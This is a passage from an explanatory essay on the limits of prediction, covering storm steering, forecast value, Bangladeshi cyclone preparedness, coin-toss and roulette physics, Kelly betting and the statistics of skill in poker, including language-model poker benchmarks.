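The first obstacle is the amount of water vapour involved. Sawada and colleagues' controller lowered humidity by about 0.5 grams per kilogram of air in the lowest 500 metres. Across 1,000 km², that is nearly 300,000 tonnes of water vapour at a time. Keeping the sea from supplying it would require cutting evaporation by between a quarter and a half. They suggest that a thin chemical film on the water might achieve this, since such films have cut evaporation by up to 50% in ideal conditions. Nobody yet knows how a film would behave in hurricane seas or affect marine life.

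Crews would also have little time, because the best place to intervene moves around the storm and they would have to reach a new patch of ocean every hour. AI Impacts accepts that the weather is partly controllable, but notes that a controller would have to adjust its inputs daily as uncertainties grow. More intelligence can help choose better patches, but ships or aircraft would still have to reach them in time.

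Getting consent to steer a storm may be harder than getting the equipment. The meteorologist Kerry Emanuel told Gizmodo that Sandy's altered track still passed dangerously close to Cape Cod and Nantucket, and that anyone who steered a storm away from New Jersey and into Nantucket could expect lawsuits. Because forecasts are uncertain, neither the people who steered the storm nor the people it hit could prove what it would otherwise have done. Miyoshi and Sun call for social, ethical and legal agreement before any real operation, since weather that suits one group may harm another.

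Governments may also see storm steering as a weapon. A treaty in force since 1978 bans the hostile use of techniques that modify the environment on a large scale. It permits peaceful uses, but after a flood a neighbouring country might find it difficult to tell whether the steering was hostile.

### How much warning an adaptable planner needs

The other approach is to leave the weather alone and adapt to it. Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, ask how valuable long-range forecasts are to someone who can keep adjusting. In their model, a planner chooses a level X in each period, and the best level θ changes unpredictably. The cost in each period is

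½(X − θ)² + ½α(X − previous X)²

The first term is the cost of being badly adapted. The second is the cost of adjusting, where α sets how expensive change is. Because this cost rises with the square of the change, making a change in several small steps costs less than making it all at once, so early warning is valuable. In each period, the planner receives new forecasts for all future periods and multiplies a cost by β if it falls one period later.

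The best policy is a weighted average of the present level and the forecasts of θ. For α = 1 and β = 0.95, Millner and Heyen's formula gives a weight of 0.39 to the present level, 0.39 to the forecast for the current period, and 0.14, 0.05 and 0.02 to the forecasts for the next three periods. All later forecasts together get about 0.01.

A hypothetical reservoir manager keeps some space empty for floodwater. Releasing water too quickly floods the land downstream, so abrupt changes are costly. The ideal empty space is 10 units until the weather turns wet, when it jumps permanently to 20. If the manager learns ten days ahead that this will certainly happen, the best response that day is to add only about 0.0003 units of empty space. The table gives the total cost, valued on the day of the jump, for different warning times.

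| When the manager learns of the jump | Cost if adjusting is cheap (α = 1) | Cost if adjusting is expensive (α = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| One day late | 79.1 | 171.1 |
| Just in time for that day's decision | 30.6 | 127.5 |
| One day earlier | 23.7 | 104.5 |
| Two days earlier | 22.7 | 92.3 |
| Five days earlier | 22.6 | 80.8 |
| Any number of days earlier | 22.6 | 78.8 |

When adjustment costs are low, two days' warning is worth almost as much as unlimited warning. When they are ten times as high, longer warning helps more, but five days still provides most of the benefit. Millner and Heyen regard α = 3 as fairly large, so the right-hand column is an extreme case.

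They then asked how a planner would divide a fixed total amount of forecast accuracy among different lead times. The planner put most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little into those more than ten periods ahead, even when adjusting was expensive and the distant future very uncertain. This is because a good short-range forecast corrects the errors of earlier long-range ones. If a planner ignores this and values each forecast separately, long-range forecasts can look more valuable than short-range ones.

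The result doesn't cover every decision. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), a summary from the American Economic Association, gives the example of farmers, who have to choose a crop at the start of the season and can't change it two months later, so they need a forecast that covers the season. The model also assumes that errors of the same size do equal harm in all circumstances, which is false if one mistake can kill thousands of people. And the planner in the model can't affect θ, so the result applies to a town adapting to storms but not to a government trying to steer them.

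### Cyclones in Bangladesh

Bangladesh shows how much preparation can reduce deaths from storms that no one can stop. In November 1970 a cyclone pushed the sea over the low coast and islands of what was then East Pakistan and killed several hundred thousand people, most of whom drowned. Another, in April 1991, killed more than 100,000. Cyclone Sidr, also a very powerful storm, killed a few thousand in November 2007. The 1970 dead were never counted exactly, but the 2007 toll was roughly a hundredth as large, although the population had more than doubled.

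After 1970 the government and the Red Crescent recruited volunteers to carry warnings from village to village, and over the following decades the country built raised concrete shelters and embankments. The deaths in 1991 showed that warnings were not enough, because many people had no shelter within reach. Preparation doesn't explain all of the improvement, because storms also differ in the height of their surge and in where they land. Sidr came ashore partly over the Sundarbans mangrove forest, which absorbed some of its force.

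The two main measures, shelters and evacuation, need very different forecasts. A shelter takes years to plan and build, but its builders only need to know that strong cyclones will keep hitting that coast, which they can learn from the historical record. Evacuation requires a forecast of the particular storm, but a day or two of warning is enough. Such warnings have become much more reliable. AEA reports that 72-hour forecasts of hurricane tracks are now more accurate than 24-hour forecasts were forty years ago.

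Evacuation doesn't require a precise forecast, either. Suppose that a family loses 1 unit by spending a night in a shelter, through missed work and unguarded animals, and 1,000 by staying at home when the surge arrives. The family should leave whenever the chance of a surge is above 0.1%. Most of these evacuations will be unnecessary, and people who have left home several times for nothing may ignore the next warning. A better forecast helps here mainly by reducing false alarms. Shelters and embankments can also encourage more people to settle on exposed land, which raises the number at risk if a warning fails.

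## Coin tosses and roulette: when randomness can be beaten

Unlike a town preparing for cyclones in general, a gambler has to bet on one particular outcome. Coins and roulette wheels suit gambling because nobody at the table can predict them. But they are unpredictable mostly because of what people at the table don't measure, and observers with better instruments have predicted both.

### The physics of a coin toss

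In 1986 the mathematician Joseph Keller analysed the simplest possible toss. A very thin coin starts heads up, spins end over end, meets no air resistance and lands without bouncing. Mahadevan and Yong (2011), in *Probability, physics, and the coin toss*, explain that the result then depends only on the coin's upward speed u and its rate of spin. The coin stays in the air for 2u/g seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so

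number of turns = turns per second × 2u/g

A coin tossed heads up lands heads if the number of turns it makes is within a quarter of a whole number. Suppose it leaves the hand at 2.45 metres a second, turning 40 times a second. It stays up for half a second, makes 20 turns and lands heads. With 2.5% more spin it would make 20.5 turns and land tails. Few people can control a toss that precisely, so heads and tails come up about equally often. Keller proved that the coin becomes exactly fair only as its speed and spin approach infinity.

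This sensitivity to small differences is milder than chaos. While the coin is in the air, an error in the measured spin causes an error in the predicted angle that grows in proportion to time, not exponentially. An observer who measures ten times more accurately can therefore predict a toss with ten times as many turns, whereas in a chaotic system the same improvement would let them predict only a fixed amount of time further ahead.

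A machine that launches a coin the same way every time can remove the uncertainty from a toss. The statistician Persi Diaconis had Harvard engineers build him a mechanical coin flipper, and Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004) reports that a coin launched in exactly the same way landed the same way. The machine could produce heads every time, according to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA, 2009). People can also bias a toss by hand, though less reliably. Prof Matt's *Nazis, oto-laryngologists, the King of Belgium and dinosaurs* describes a 2009 experiment in which 13 doctors each tried to throw as many heads as possible in 300 tosses. All 13 threw more heads than tails, and the best threw 203 heads.

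### The side that starts on top

Real coins also wobble. Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery showed in 2007 that the wobble favours the side that starts on top. While the coin is in the air, an arrow sticking straight out of its heads face would sweep out a circle around the direction of the coin's angular momentum, which stays fixed. Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) traces the bias to the position of this circle, which usually lies more on the side where the arrow began.

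If the coin starts level with heads up, and ψ is the angle between the arrow and the direction of the angular momentum, the arrow's height after it has gone an angle φ round the circle is

cos²ψ + sin²ψ cos φ

When ψ is 90°, the coin spins end over end, the first term is zero and heads faces up half the time. At any other angle the first term is positive, so heads faces up for more than half the flight. For a vigorous toss with ψ between 45° and 90°, the chance of landing on the starting side is ½ + arcsin(cot²ψ)/π. At 80°, this is about 51%. Below 45° the coin never turns over, although it may look as if it does, so a cheat could use such a toss.

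Diaconis and his colleagues measured the wobble in a small number of human tosses, using ribbons attached to coins and high-speed video, and predicted a same-side rate of about 51%. *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 350,757 tosses. Forty-eight people filmed themselves tossing 44 kinds of coin. The coins landed on their starting side 50.8% of the time, with a 95% credible interval of 50.6% to 50.9%, and landed heads 50.0% of the time.

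Same-side rates varied widely between people, from 48.7% to 60.1%. Leaving out the four highest reduced the overall rate to 50.6%. The overall rate also fell with practice, from about 51.5% at the start. Bartoš and colleagues think that roughly 10,000 tosses, or ten hours of work, might almost eliminate the bias, perhaps because people learn to toss with less wobble. The tossers knew the hypothesis, so some could have tossed in ways that favored it. The researchers consider this unlikely but can't exclude it.

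Someone who sees which side of the coin starts on top and bets a dollar on it 1,000 times would make about $16 on average, while a bettor who doesn't see it has an even chance of winning each toss. The uncertainty about the starting side comes from missing information, so covering the coin before the toss removes the advantage.

### Timing a roulette ball

Roulette gives an observer more time. The croupier spins the wheel one way and the ball the other around a sloping rim. The ball slows, drops off the rim, usually hits a metal deflector and bounces into one of the numbered pockets. A European wheel has 37 pockets and a winning bet on one number pays 35 to 1, so a random bet loses 2.7% of the stake on average. Casinos have traditionally accepted bets for some time after the ball starts moving.

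Small and Tse (2012), in *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, explain why those few seconds matter. On a level table, the ball always leaves the rim at the same speed, which depends on the slope and radius of the rim. The time left before it drops is therefore roughly

(present speed − drop-off speed) / rate of slowing

An observer can estimate the speeds of a roulette ball and wheel by timing one lap of each. Until the ball hits a deflector, the prediction error grows only in proportion to the measurement errors or their squares. After that, the ball's path is much harder to predict, and an observer can at best estimate how widely the final pocket will scatter around the predicted one.

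In 1955 the mathematician Edward Thorp had the idea of predicting where a roulette ball would land. From November 1960 to June 1961 he built a computer to do this with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. *The Invention of the First Wearable Computer* (Thorp, 1998) describes a device with twelve transistors, about the size of a cigarette packet. The wearer timed the wheel and ball with switches under the big toes, and a tiny loudspeaker in the ear then played one of eight tones, each standing for an eighth of the wheel. Shannon's basement workshop also held a coin tosser that he could set to a chosen number of turns.

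The device didn't have to be very accurate. Thorp and Shannon calculated that they would make money if the standard deviation of their total error was below about 16 pockets, and they achieved about 10, which is more than a quarter of the wheel. If the errors follow a bell curve of that width, the most likely number on a 38-pocket American wheel comes up about 4% of the time instead of 2.6%. At a payout of 35 to 1, each dollar bet on that number returns $1.44 on average, which matches the 44% expected gain Thorp reports from the laboratory.

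The casino evidence is much thinner. The two men and their wives went to Las Vegas in the summer of 1961 and bet with ten-cent chips. Thorp writes that the predictions were consistent with the laboratory figure, but the hair-thin wires to the loudspeaker kept breaking, so they never bet seriously. In the 1970s a group that included the physicists Doyne Farmer and Norman Packard hid a microprocessor in a shoe. They also reported an edge of 44% and had trouble with the hardware.

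Small and Tse tried a similar method on a casino-grade wheel, recording by hand when the ball and wheel passed a fixed point. They picked the correct half of the wheel in 13 of 22 spins, which would give an average return of 18% on even-money bets. This is weak evidence, because a player choosing 18 of the 37 pockets at random would win at least 13 of 22 spins about 22% of the time, although Small and Tse give a p-value below 0.15. Confirming an edge that large would take about 180 spins.

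Small and Tse also mounted a camera above the wheel and recorded 700 spins. The predicted pocket came up more often than chance would explain, and a pocket about a quarter of a turn earlier came up less often. Thirty of the 37 positions showed no clear departure from chance, so most of the scatter remained. A tilted table makes prediction easier, because the ball tends to drop from the rim on one side. Thorp found enough tilt on about a third of the Las Vegas wheels he studied, and Small and Tse confirmed that 0.2° is more than enough.

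### The casino's reply

Thorp saw from the start that casinos had a "perfect countermeasure", which was to forbid bets once the ball was moving. A predictor would then have to forecast the croupier's throw before it happened. On a well-balanced wheel every bet would lose 2.7% on average, and even the most intelligent player could do no better than not play, although the physics of the wheel would be unchanged.

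Thorp rarely found casinos using the rule, presumably because late bets bring in money. Small and Tse expect that small changes to the wheel's friction or level, or to how the croupier throws the ball, would also remove much of a predictor's slim margin. Casinos have adjusted their wheels before. In one version of a much-told story, an English mechanic named Jagger paid assistants to record the results of six wheels at Monte Carlo in 1873, found a bias in each and won heavily. The casino moved the wheels between tables, but he learned to recognise them. It then rearranged the partitions between the pockets, which ended his advantage.

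The law also affects how much a gambler can gain from prediction. In 1985, Nevada made it a crime to use devices that predict the outcomes of casino games. But in London, police arrested three gamblers in 2004 after they won £1.3 million at the Ritz, apparently with a laser scanner and mobile phones, and the authorities decided that they had broken no law and let them keep the money.

### Chance that nobody is known to beat

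Better cameras do not seem to help predict some quantum events, such as when a particular radioactive atom will decay. Quantum theory gives only probabilities for these events, and no one is known to have predicted them more accurately. One might naturally suspect that hidden variables, facts about the particles that physicists haven't yet measured, determine the results in advance.

In 1964 the physicist John Bell showed how to test a large class of such theories. The idea is easiest to see as a game for two players in separate rooms:

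1. A referee sends each player a random question, 0 or 1, and each player answers 0 or 1.
2. They win if their answers match, except when both questions are 1, when they win if their answers differ.
3. They may agree on any plan beforehand, but cannot communicate during the game.

No plan wins more than 75% of the time, because if the answers match for the first three pairs of questions, they must also match for the fourth, where the players need them to differ. Players can win about 85% of the time by basing their answers on measurements of entangled particles, which quantum theory predicts will be correlated. Physicists have exceeded the 75% limit in many experiments equivalent to this game. In 2015, teams in Delft, Vienna and Boulder did so while closing the two main loopholes, the possibilities that the particles might communicate and that the detectors might miss an unrepresentative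 share of them.

The experiments rule out hidden variables only if no influence travels between the rooms faster than light, the referee's choices are independent of whatever the particles carry, and each measurement has a single result. Physicists who want a deterministic theory reject one of these assumptions. In David Bohm's theory, influences can be instant. In superdeterminism, the referee's choices depend on the hidden variables, and in the many-worlds interpretation, every result occurs.

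Even if one of these theories is true, a superintelligent gambler probably couldn't use it to predict the results. If someone knew the hidden variables well enough to predict every answer, and the referee's choices were independent, that person could sometimes tell from the answer in one room which question the referee had asked in the other, sooner than light could carry the news. Bohm's theory avoids this by making the necessary knowledge unobtainable. So if faster-than-light signals are impossible, nobody can fully predict the results of these experiments. That conclusion depends on physics being right about signals, but it is much better supported than any claim that a coin toss is random.

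### Is everyday chance quantum too?

Albrecht and Phillips (2012) argue in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* that all the chance people successfully reason about comes from quantum events. In billiards, the uncertainty principle leaves a minimum error of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ m in how two balls meet. Each collision multiplies this error by about 1 + 2l/r, where r is the ball's radius and l is the distance it travels between collisions. For a ball of radius 2.9 cm that travels a metre, the multiplier is about 70, so the error reaches the size of the ball after eight collisions. The multiplier in Heninger's pinball game is only 5, so under the same limit the ball's path stays predictable for about 22 bounces. For molecules in air and water, the error reaches the size of the molecule after one collision.

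They then apply this to coins. The timing of human nerve signals varies by about a millisecond, apparently because molecules in the surrounding fluid jostle at random. By the billiards argument that jostling is quantum, so the variation in timing is too. In their model this variation changes the coin's rotation by about half a turn, which makes the outcome a quantum event.

Albrecht and Phillips's example is far from an ordinary toss. A coin one centimetre across leaves the hand at 10 metres a second, fast enough to rise about five metres, and by their formula it spins more than 600 times a second. At 40 turns a second, the same variation in timing changes the result by only about 0.03 of a turn, or 10°, which is too little to randomise the toss. Variation in the force of the thumb could still randomise it, and might also have quantum causes, but their calculation doesn't cover it. They admit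 that they have probably left out significant factors and call the result a plausibility argument.

They say one counterexample would refute their claim, and they discuss a candidate from the physicist Sean Carroll, a bet on the millionth digit of π. The digit doesn't depend on quantum physics, but someone who hasn't looked it up would reasonably give each possible value a 10% chance. They reply that such a bet is fair only if whoever picks the digit's position does so without regard to its value, and that quantum noise in the picker's brain ensures this. The reply explains why such bets would break even over many digits, but it's less convincing for a person who is unsure about one digit, because a computer could work out that digit without measuring anything in the physical world.

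The claim remains contested. Albrecht and Phillips cite other physicists who treat quantum probabilities as fundamental, and several whose theories rely on classical probabilities. *FAQBism* (2018) takes a different view, QBism, in which every probability, including those in quantum theory, expresses an agent's own beliefs.

Even if the quantum argument is right, it applies only to predictions made before the coin leaves the hand. Quantum noise in the tosser's nerves may make the result unpredictable a minute beforehand. Once the coin is in the air, the noise has already affected its speed and spin, and a camera can measure both. Predicting the result is then much easier, as it is for a roulette player who can bet after the ball is moving.

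### Growing money on a 60% coin

A gambler who can't improve the forecast can still choose how much to bet. When Thorp needed a rule for this, Shannon referred him to a 1956 paper in which John Kelly recommended betting to maximise the average logarithm of one's wealth. The logarithm is useful because each bet multiplies a gambler's wealth by some factor when the stake is a share of that wealth.

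Take a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and a bookmaker who offers even money. If a gambler stakes a fraction f on heads each time, the long-run growth rate, in doublings (or bits) per toss, is

0.6 log₂(1 + f) + 0.4 log₂(1 − f)

This is greatest when f is 0.6 − 0.4, or 20%.

| Share of money staked on each toss | Growth in bits per toss | What typically happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.022 | Doubles about every 46 tosses |
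| 20% | 0.029 | Doubles about every 34 tosses |
| 30% | 0.021 | Doubles about every 47 tosses |
| 40% | −0.004 | Halves about every 283 tosses |
| 100% | Minus infinity | Loses everything at the first tail |

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a gambler bets on heads at even odds. Staking 20% of their money on each toss typically doubles it about every 34 tosses, while staking 40% tends to lose it slowly, even though the forecast is the same. Staking everything on each toss gives the highest average result, but only because of a tiny chance of an enormous win. A gambler who does this has a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten tosses.

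Predicting a coin toss correctly 61% of the time instead of 60% raises the growth rate of the bettor's money by about a fifth. With a very small edge, the money grows slowly. For the same-side bias of 50.8%, Kelly's rule says to stake 1.6% of the bankroll, which doubles about every 5,400 tosses. By then, a single tosser would have lost about half the bias through practice. For the roulette computer, with a 4% chance at 35 to 1, the rule gives a stake of about 1.3% on the best number. Thorp spread his bets over several neighbouring numbers, which reduced the average gain a little and the risk a great deal.

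Accuracy on the 60% coin can never exceed 60%, but Kelly's formula sets no limit on the winnings. Starting with £1 and staking 20% each time, a gambler would typically have about £555 million after 1,000 tosses, though nobody would take the later bets. If the bookmaker refuses stakes above £100, the gambler reaches that limit with £500, typically after about 310 tosses. From then on the average gain is £20 a toss, and the typical total after 1,000 tosses is about £14,000. A sensible bookmaker would change the odds or close the game long before that.

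Thorp ran into this limit with another device, a matchbox-sized computer he built in 1961 to predict the wheel of fortune, a simpler casino game. He expected it to gain more than 200% on each bet, but the game attracted too few other bets to hide his late wagers and conspicuous wins.

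## Skill and luck in poker

A poker player has to win money from other players who are trying to win it back, whereas a coin or a roulette wheel doesn't respond to the gambler. The cards are still random, so luck can hide a better player's advantage for a very long time. An opponent who plays well enough can also reduce that advantage to nothing.

Most research uses Texas hold'em, in which each player holds two private cards and shares five face-up cards with everyone else. Players bet before the shared cards appear and again as they arrive. In the no-limit game a player may bet everything they have on the table, while in the limit game the bets have fixed sizes. Two players must bet before seeing their cards, and the larger of these bets, the big blind, is the usual unit for measuring results.

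### How many hands an edge needs

A player's win rate is their average profit in big blinds per 100 hands. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, put the win rate of a strong professional at about 5. A reasonable round figure for the standard deviation is 100 big blinds per 100 hands. Over n batches of 100 hands, a player with win rate w and standard deviation s makes nw on average, with a scatter of s√n. The profit therefore outgrows the scatter, but slowly:

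| Hands played | Average profit (big blinds) | Standard deviation (big blinds) | Chance that the better player is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 100 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 316 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 3,162 | 94% |
| 160,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 98% |

Statisticians often ask for a result at least two standard errors from zero before they rule out luck. The expected profit reaches that level after 100 × (2s/w)² hands, which is 160,000 in this example. At about 30 hands an hour, a typical casino speed, that takes more than 5,000 hours. Even then, the actual profit falls short of that level about half the time. An edge half as large needs four times as many hands.

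Results vary more with only two players. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports a simulation of a million hands of two-player no-limit hold'em, in which results had a standard deviation equivalent to about 130 big blinds per 100 hands.

Short trials can therefore be badly misleading. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) tested several language models over 100 hands each against Slumbot, a strong older poker program. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini won about 235 big blinds per 100 hands, nearly 50 times a strong professional's win rate. The standard error in a trial that short is about 130 big blinds per 100 hands, so the result is less than two standard errors from zero. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the same model played 180,000 hands against nine other language models and lost 95 big blinds per 100 hands, the worst result of the ten.

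### Taking the luck out of the cards

Matches between programs and professionals had the same problem. In 2015 four professionals beat a program called Claudico over 80,000 hands by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin. Burch and colleagues point out that the result was on the edge of statistical significance. With a standard deviation of 130 big blinds per 100 hands, the standard error over 80,000 hands is 4.6, so the margin was about two standard errors.

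Two years later, Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* reported a clearer result. Their program Libratus played 120,000 hands of the two-player game against four top specialists. The match took 20 days, from morning to evening, with a prize pool of $200,000, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026). Libratus finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. That is 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, about three times a strong professional's usual win rate. The reported statistical significance was 99.98%, and Libratus also beat each of the four individually.

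AIVAT, the method that Burch and colleagues introduced, reaches a firm result with far fewer hands. It needs to know the full strategy of at least one player, which is usually a program whose developers can look up how likely it was to take each action. It then corrects the result of every hand:

1. When the dealer turns over a card, estimate how much each possible card would have been worth to the player. Subtract the value of the card that came, and add the average over all the cards that could have come.
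2. Do the same for the known player's own random choices, such as whether it happened to bluff.
3. Replace the known player's private cards with every hand it could have held, weighted by how likely it was to bet the same way with each. The opponent couldn't see those cards, so would have acted in the same way.

Suppose that a good card adds 10 chips to a player's result, a bad card takes away 10, the two are equally likely, and the player's skill adds 1. The results are 11 and −9, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 10. If the good card is estimated to be worth 8 chips and the bad one −8, subtracting these estimates gives corrected results of 3 and −1. The average is still 1, but the standard deviation is 2, so a researcher needs only one twenty-fifth as many hands for the same precision. Bad estimates can't bias the average. Someone who valued the good card at −2 and the bad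 one at +2 would get 13 and −11, which still average 1 but have a standard deviation of 12.

Burch and colleagues proved that AIVAT's average stays correct whatever estimates it uses, so players can't improve their scores by playing to suit the method. In their simulations of two-player no-limit hold'em, AIVAT cut the standard deviation from about 130 big blinds per 100 hands to about 40. Because the number of hands required grows with the square of the standard deviation, proving an edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands takes about 26,000 hands instead of 270,000. Some luck remains because AIVAT can't correct for the random choices of an opponent whose strategy is unknown, and it can't help two people find out which of them is better.

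In 2019 AIVAT made it possible to test Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em, in a reasonable time. According to Carnegie Mellon University, which developed it with Facebook, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million. It won the equivalent of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, according to Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em*. The standard error was 2.5, so an evenly matched player would have done as well by luck about 3% of the time. Without AIVAT, the standard error would have been about 10, and the result would have been very weak evidence that Pluribus was the better player. In another experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won by 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands.

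### How well language models play

Libratus and Pluribus were built only for poker, while language models learn about it from books, forums and commentary. The language models' early contests were too short to rank them. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 won a five-day contest between nine models, and TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* credits its consistency. SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results* lists a profit of $36,691 for o3 after 3,799 hands and $33,641 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came second. With a standard deviation of 100 big blinds per 100 hands, luck alone would typically shift a player's result over that many hands by about 620 big blinds. The $3,050 gap between the two models is smaller than that unless the big blind was below about $5, which would be tiny for players who started with $100,000.

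Provost and colleagues used AIVAT to test models against GTO Wizard AI, a program made by their own company, which sells poker training. Each model played 5,000 hands. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) later tested newer models against the same program, with and without extra help.

| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI (big blinds per 100 hands) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 |
| A program that folds whenever it can't check | −64.6 ± 3.3 |
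| Grok 4 | −60.0 ± 15.1 |
| Slumbot, over 150,000 hands | −19.4 ± 4.1 |
| GPT-5.3, the best model in the original test | −16.0 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 with an ordinary prompt | −13.2 ± 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 with expert rules | −5.7 ± 2.1 |

GPT-5.3 lost far less than GPT-4, but it still lost about three times as much as a strong professional usually wins. Some of its errors were basic. It misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. Li and colleagues found that models can explain the ideas behind good play but often apply the wrong one in a particular hand. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* reports a similar gap between models' knowledge and their play.

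Experienced players wrote the expert rules to try to close that gap. The rules gave advice for about 60 betting situations and 23 classes of hand, and software showed the model only the advice that applied to its current decision. This cut GPT-5.5's losses by more than half. Luck can't account for most of the losses, since better decisions removed them, but the knowledge behind those decisions came from people.

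Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had ten models play one another. To reduce the effect of luck, each pair played every deal twice, swapping cards and seats the second time. Over 20,000 hands per pair, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, winning 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands. Yet it won only 57% to 76% of its 100-hand matches, depending on the opponent. An edge of that size, with a standard deviation of 130 big blinds per 100 hands, would win about 64% of matches under a normal distribution.

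*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan et al., 2026) extended the tournament to 28 models. GPT-6 Astra ranked first at poker, though its rating's uncertainty range overlaps with that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which came second. These rankings compare language models only with each other, so they can't show whether any would beat a professional.

### A strategy that nobody can beat

Luck makes an advantage hard to see, but in a two-player game the advantage itself may also have a limit. The simplest example is rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. A player who rolls a hidden die and chooses each option a third of the time averages

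⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × (−1) = 0

whatever the opponent does. A superintelligence that knew the strategy perfectly would still only break even against a child with a die. The child's randomness is a defence, and it works as long as the opponent can't see or predict the die.

This is an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average in a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player game of this kind has one. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2023), a blog post, explains that poker researchers want such strategies because they guarantee that a player will not lose in the long run.

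Two-player limit hold'em shows how low this cap can be in a real game. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta published a strategy that would lose less than 0.1 big blinds per 100 hands to a perfect opponent, averaged over both seats. Plomecka and colleagues list the game as essentially weakly solved, which means researchers know a nearly unbeatable way to play it from the first deal. Results in limit hold'em vary by roughly 50 big blinds per 100 hands, so proving an edge of 0.1 would take about 100 million hands, or more than a century of playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day.

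No-limit hold'em is far larger, and nobody has solved it. Provost and colleagues say that GTO Wizard AI can be beaten only by a very small margin, but they can't calculate that margin exactly. If they are right, no future player, however intelligent, could win much from it in the two-player game.

The cap protects only people who play close to the equilibrium. Suppose someone plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, gaining an average of 0.25 a round. The equilibrium player would gain nothing from the same mistake. But always playing paper is risky, because the other player may notice, switch to scissors and win every round.

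In poker, unlike rock-paper-scissors, some choices lose money even against an equilibrium player, such as folding an excellent hand for no reason. This is why GTO Wizard AI can win without adapting to its opponents. Other mistakes lose money only if the opponent exploits them. GPT-5.3 re-raises before the shared cards appear only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent could fold in response. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to exploit such habits, so the losses in the table probably understate what an opponent that did could win from these models.

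The guarantee also fails with more than two players. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who is alone in their choice pays the other two one chip each. If all three choose at random, everyone breaks even on average. But if two of them secretly agree to make the same random choice each time, the third is the odd one out in half the rounds and loses an average of one chip a round, however well they play. This can happen in poker even without collusion, since one player's mistakes can benefit a second at the expense of a third. The forum post *Let’s Read*, a commentary on the Pluribus paper, adds that equilibria for several players are hard to compute and may not matter. Pluribus had no guarantee against losing, so the evidence for its strength comes entirely from its results.

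### Measuring the share of skill

Courts and regulators often have to decide whether a game is mostly skill or mostly luck, because many countries regulate games of chance more strictly. Peter Duersch, Marco Lambrecht and Jörg Oechssler (2020) proposed a test in *Measuring Skill and Chance in Games*. They rated players with the Elo system from chess, in which a larger ratings gap means the stronger player is more likely to win. If skill matters a lot, the ratings spread widely. To represent a game that is half skill, they took real chess results and replaced half of them with coin flips. Ratings in online poker were less spread out than in this half-random chess, and resembled those in chess with about three quarters of the results replaced by coin flips.

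The finding depends on how many hands count as one game. With an edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands and a standard deviation of 100, the better player wins 52% of 100-hand matches, a gap of about 14 Elo points. In matches of 10,000 hands, the same player wins 69% of the time and the gap is about 140 points, although neither player's skill has changed. The models in Plomecka and colleagues' tournament span 439 points at poker and up to 1,648 in their other games, but each poker match lasted only 100 hands.

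The test also depends on who is playing. Suppose the members of a group each play 10,000 hands, so that luck alone gives their measured win rates a standard deviation of 10 big blinds per 100 hands. If their true win rates also have a standard deviation of 10, luck accounts for half the variance in the results. If better training narrows the differences between them to 5, luck accounts for 80%, and at 2 it accounts for 96%. The investment writer Michael Mauboussin calls this the paradox of skill: luck accounts for more of the variance as players become closer in skill, even if all of them are playing better than before.

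The tournament's scheduling shows the same effect. Plomecka and colleagues stopped a pairing early once it was clear which model was better. Across all ten games, pairs within 40 Elo points of each other used 95.6% of their allotted matches, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 15.5%.

The large role of luck among human players is weak evidence about how a much better player would do. The four top professionals who played Libratus in 2017 were so close in ability that it would have taken a very long time to tell them apart, yet Libratus beat them all.

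### Opponents, stakes and the number of hands

Poker players can often choose their opponents, though not their cards. Grok 4 came third in Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' tournament, winning 27.1 big blinds per 100 hands, although it won more than half its matches against only three of its nine opponents. Much of its profit came from lopsided pairings, including one against GPT-5 mini in which it won 90% of matches. Finding opponents who make expensive mistakes can be worth more than a small improvement in one's own play. It also makes skill easier to detect, since a player who doubles their edge needs only a quarter as many hands to prove it. Casino fees reduce that edge, so a player who would win 5 big blinds per 100 hands before fees loses money if the house takes 6.

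Stakes determine whether a good player survives the bad runs. For someone who keeps playing at the same stakes with a win rate of w and a standard deviation of s per 100 hands, the chance of eventually losing a bankroll of B big blinds is roughly

e^(−2wB/s²)

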